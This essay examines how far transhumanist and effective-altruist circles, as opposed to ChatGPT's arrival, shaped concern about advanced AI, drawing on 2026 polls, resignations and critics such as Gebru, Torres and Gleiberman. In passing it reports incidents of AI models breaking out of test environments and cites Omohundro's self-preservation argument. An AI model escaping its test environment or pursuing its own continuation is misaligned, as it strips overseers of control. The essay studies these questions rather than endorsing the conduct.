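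Clark defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. His evidence included AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, new drug candidates and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He said the economists present should care because for half a century countries had needed more and more researchers to find new ideas, and machines that could do research might reverse that trend. Hanson had emphasised the same difficulty in 1998.

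Clark credited the idea to "researchers and science fiction authors" and quoted Vinge's 1993 paper. This was fair, since Vinge did not need the Extropy Institute to reach an audience. But Clark described a milder singularity than Vinge did. Vinge thought people's models of the future would fail, while Clark told officials they could prepare for the change and share the benefits. His listeners may have left thinking that "singularity" meant very fast economic progress, an idea close to More's Surge.

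Five weeks earlier, Clark's former colleague Jacob Coxon had reached far more people with a warning. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September and wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Time* had a circulation of about three million when it ran its 2011 cover story on Kurzweil, although a subscriber who opens a magazine probably pays more attention than someone who scrolls past a post.

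Coxon's argument went back to Good's self-improving machines and Vinge's fear of an arms race. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Unlike Good and Vinge, he spoke from experience of the companies. He also gave up his shares, so it is harder to dismiss his warning as an advertisement for Anthropic's technology.

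Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger had worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, which most people who saw the exchange would not have known. The MPR News report, from the Associated Press, linked the resignation to incidents that summer in which AI models had broken out of test environments, but did not mention transhumanism or the Singularity.

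### What the polls measured

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released three weeks after Coxon resigned, asked American adults: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concluded that 73% believed there was a risk. That is probably right, but the wording made it easy to express concern, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely.

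A stricter question got a much smaller number. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The two results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance at 10% has good reason to be very concerned but should not call extinction likely.

The table gives some of the main results from 2026, with sample sizes where the pollster or Roser published them alongside the results.

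| Poll | Respondents | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June (Jain) | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% said it was |
| Pew, June (Roser) | 3,488 adults | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Adults nationwide | Whether AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
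| Ipsos, October (Roser) | 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

Other polls found similar concern. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% held that view in October. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it. These results count against a prediction in a book that reprinted the AAAI report in 2012 as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. A commentator there wrote that more and more people would become involved with the Singularity, "mostly for happy reasons".

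These results still fall well short of broad agreement with Yudkowsky. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, and only about one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely did.

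None of these questions measures whether people know where the ideas came from. It would be useful to ask respondents whether they had heard of transhumanism and the Singularity, and what they thought each word meant, because someone who says they know the Singularity might be thinking of Kurzweil's merger with machines, Vinge's superhuman minds or a black hole.

A large part of the public now shares the fear of advanced AI that Bostrom and Yudkowsky publicised, but far fewer people share the hopes for human enhancement that first brought transhumanists together. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in November 2021 about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information much faster and more accurately, 13% thought widespread use would be good for society and 56% thought it would be bad.

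### The case that transhumanists built the field

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known argument that transhumanism has had a large influence in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share people, money and the goal of a technological utopia, which drives the race to build AGI. They also trace the movements to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading British eugenicist.

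There is strong evidence that people from these movements helped to create the AI companies:

- **Vocabulary.** Shane Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel, who made it popular in the 2000s. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997 in a paper for a Foresight Institute conference.
- **DeepMind.** Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Summit and met Peter Thiel through it. Thiel became an early investor, as did Tallinn.
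- **OpenAI.** Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind to get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.
- **Anthropic.** Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to effective altruism, invested about $500 million the next year.

Altman's statement is the most useful evidence because it describes an influence on a decision, while shared acquaintances and money show only that influence was possible. But he wrote it more than seven years after OpenAI began, and he may have enjoyed crediting a man who wanted to stop AI with speeding it up.

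The argument about AI safety is different. In her 2023 working paper *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, calls the effective altruism movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and describes how she thinks transhumanists made their programme respectable.

One account starts in the late 1990s, when the extropians' libertarian politics had begun to embarrass transhumanists who wanted academics to listen to them. Bostrom, Hughes and others set up new organisations. In a 2002 essay, Hughes advised transhumanists to accept government action to make new technologies safe and share them fairly. Transhumanists then presented their projects as charity. The Singularity Institute asked potential donors in 2002 whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else, and Aubrey de Grey argued that curing ageing would save more lives than other causes.

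The next step in her account is Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste". Bostrom reasoned that if people settled other star systems, the future could contain so many of them that each second of delay would mean more than 10²⁹ fewer lives. He nevertheless concluded that safety matters more than speed. If a good future would last a billion years, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million extra years of it, so a safer path justifies a very long delay.

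Effective altruists later made this argument central to longtermism. Gleiberman points out that they also took over many particular projects, and compares extropian statements of aims with the grants that Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund promoted. She thinks the warnings work as "inoculation" because supporters of superintelligence protect the project of building it by admitting that it is dangerous. They also treat the technology as inevitable, which leaves the public to discuss how to build it safely but not whether to build it.

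Gleiberman shows convincingly that the ideas, and several of the people, moved from transhumanist mailing lists to effective altruism. She also has good evidence that many of these people still wanted superintelligence eventually. In 2018, for example, Nate Soares wrote that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it.

Her claim about motive is much weaker. A Trojan horse hides its contents, but Hughes published his advice and Bostrom published his argument. By her theory, praise for AI promotes transhumanism directly and warnings promote it indirectly, so it is hard to see what a transhumanist could say that would count against her theory. Soares now provides a test, because he and Yudkowsky want a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. By Bostrom's figures, a delay of centuries is worth accepting for safety. People who only wanted to protect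 the technology from criticism would not campaign to ban it.

Holden Karnofsky's change of mind does not fit the Trojan horse account well either, because he knew where the argument had come from and had first rejected much of it in public. He criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, while he ran GiveWell, which recommended charities that help the global poor. He later came to think that AI was a serious risk, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy, which he then led, gave OpenAI $30 million.

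### What transhumanists and historians reply

In 2023 Hughes and Eli Sennesh answered the critics in an essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They objected that the acronym treats groups with conflicting politics as a single plot and leaves out socialists who also hoped to transform humanity through science. This is a good reply to the claim that transhumanism belongs to the libertarian right, but it does not rebut the evidence about the AI companies, because their founders could have got their ideas and money from one branch of a divided movement.

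David Wood made a similar objection in his essay "Against Contractionism", which argues against grouping many different ideas under one blunt label. But when he stopped defending the word "transhumanism" in September 2026, he accepted some of the critics' objections to the people in the movement, though not their objections to its ideas.

More gives the extropian community more credit than Gebru and Torres do, claiming in 2023 that people from it "developed AI and neural nets". Hughes claims only an indirect influence on opinion about enhancement. These estimates come from people with reputations to protect, and a critic who wants to blame the movement also has a reason to exaggerate its importance.

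Historians' stronger objection to crediting transhumanists is that the worry predates them. Turing and Good had both raised it by 1965. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that if people cannot interrupt a machine quickly enough, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel published a rebuttal the same year. AI researchers could therefore have found the main problem in their own field's literature.

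Grba (2025), a severe critic who considers existential risk studies and effective altruism techno-utopian, also accepts this history. *Insidious Imaginaries* traces the idea of runaway AI to John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the 1940s, and then to Good. In Grba's account, Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge only extended it.

Transhumanists have a weak claim to have invented the worry about advanced AI, but a much better claim to have kept people working on it when most AI researchers considered it a distraction. In 1970, Good proposed an association to study the consequences of ultraintelligent machines, but no one built a lasting organisation around the problem until Yudkowsky and his donors did in 2000.

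### The case for ChatGPT

The rival explanation is that people started worrying about AI when it began to work. Selman's account supports this, and so does that of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. When Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, he explained that he had expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or more to outsmart people, but that recent systems had changed his mind.

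Public opinion moved at about the same time. Pew found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. By August 2023 the figure was 52%, and Roser gives the same figure for June 2026. Bostrom's bestseller, the Singularity Summits and Kurzweil's films all came before that increase. Pew described AI slightly differently in its 2021 question, but that cannot explain the rise between 2022 and 2023.

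The warnings also became more prominent in the same eight months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and *Time* published Yudkowsky's article. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who tried ChatGPT and then read about the statement had two reasons to worry, and a poll of their concern cannot separate the effects of the two.

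Concern about some risks may have started rising earlier. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* reports that a growing number of Americans saw AI as a risk across surveys in 2020, 2024 and 2026. But the survey question was about jobs, privacy and abuse of data, and the four-year gap between the first two surveys makes it unclear when concern began to rise.

Improvements in AI also don't fully explain the most recent changes. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could use the same chatbots and read about the same incidents. Politics probably made the difference, since the Trump administration was eager to win the race with China.

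Experts dismissed the warnings in 2009, when AI was weak, but many agreed with similar warnings in 2023, when AI was strong. Capable AI therefore mattered a great deal. It is not possible to tell how much the earlier warnings mattered, because there is no case of capable AI arriving without them to compare against.

Some evidence could still narrow the question:

- **First contact.** Researchers could ask a random sample of AI safety staff, officials and company founders where they first met the idea, and check the answers against old emails and reading lists. If most of them named ChatGPT or their own research, the transhumanist share of the credit would shrink.
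- **Language.** Phrases such as "Friendly AI" leave a trail. A historian could test whether they spread from transhumanist lists into technical papers or whether authors cited Wiener and Good instead.
- **Other countries.** If people became equally worried in places with the same chatbots but little transhumanist activity, capability would be the better explanation for public opinion.
- **Experiments.** Pollsters could show one group a warning, a second group a demonstration of a capable AI and a third group both, then compare their concern.

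What made people interested in AGI may well differ by audience. The founders and early funders of the AI companies were thinking about AGI more than ten years before ChatGPT, so its release cannot explain their interest. Most of the public had little reason to think about AGI until they could use ChatGPT.

### Did the transhumanist link damage trust?

The link with transhumanism probably did harm among experts while AI was weak. The AAAI panel grouped Kurzweil's predictions with science fiction and recommended reassuring the public. MIRI's own advisers warned that a partisan-sounding name would put researchers off. An unfamiliar argument is easier to reject when it is presented alongside cryonics and immortality, even though neither has any bearing on whether a superintelligence would be safe.

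The techno-utopian label also gives critics a reason to avoid Bostrom's argument now. Grba objects that there is no reason to expect software to make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom had already answered this objection with Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resources. Readers who know Bostrom only as a techno-utopian may never learn of that answer.

The critics' concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable. People who hope that superintelligence will cure ageing may accept more risk to get it than people who don't, especially if they also own shares in a company that builds it. Their warnings deserve belief because they go against those hopes, but more suspicion is warranted when they say a particular system is safe. Gleiberman herself shares the concern about dangerous technologies but objects to the transhumanists' reasons for it.

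She also fears that speculative dangers take attention from present ones. The polls show little sign of this among the public, since more people worry about human misuse of AI than about autonomous agents. It could still happen among officials and funders, who have limited time and money.

The link to transhumanism probably matters little to most Americans today. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and about the same share were concerned about human survival. People can easily distrust the industry and also fear its products. Coxon's posts spread as an employee's firsthand account of the race, and readers could judge them without having an opinion on transhumanism.

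An experiment could measure any remaining damage. Pollsters would give three groups the same warning, attributing it to a transhumanist philosopher for one group, an AI researcher for another and nobody for the third. With about 1,600 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between any two groups in the share who believed the warning. If fewer people believed it when it came from the philosopher, campaigners would have a reason to choose other speakers, but the warning would be no less likely to be true.
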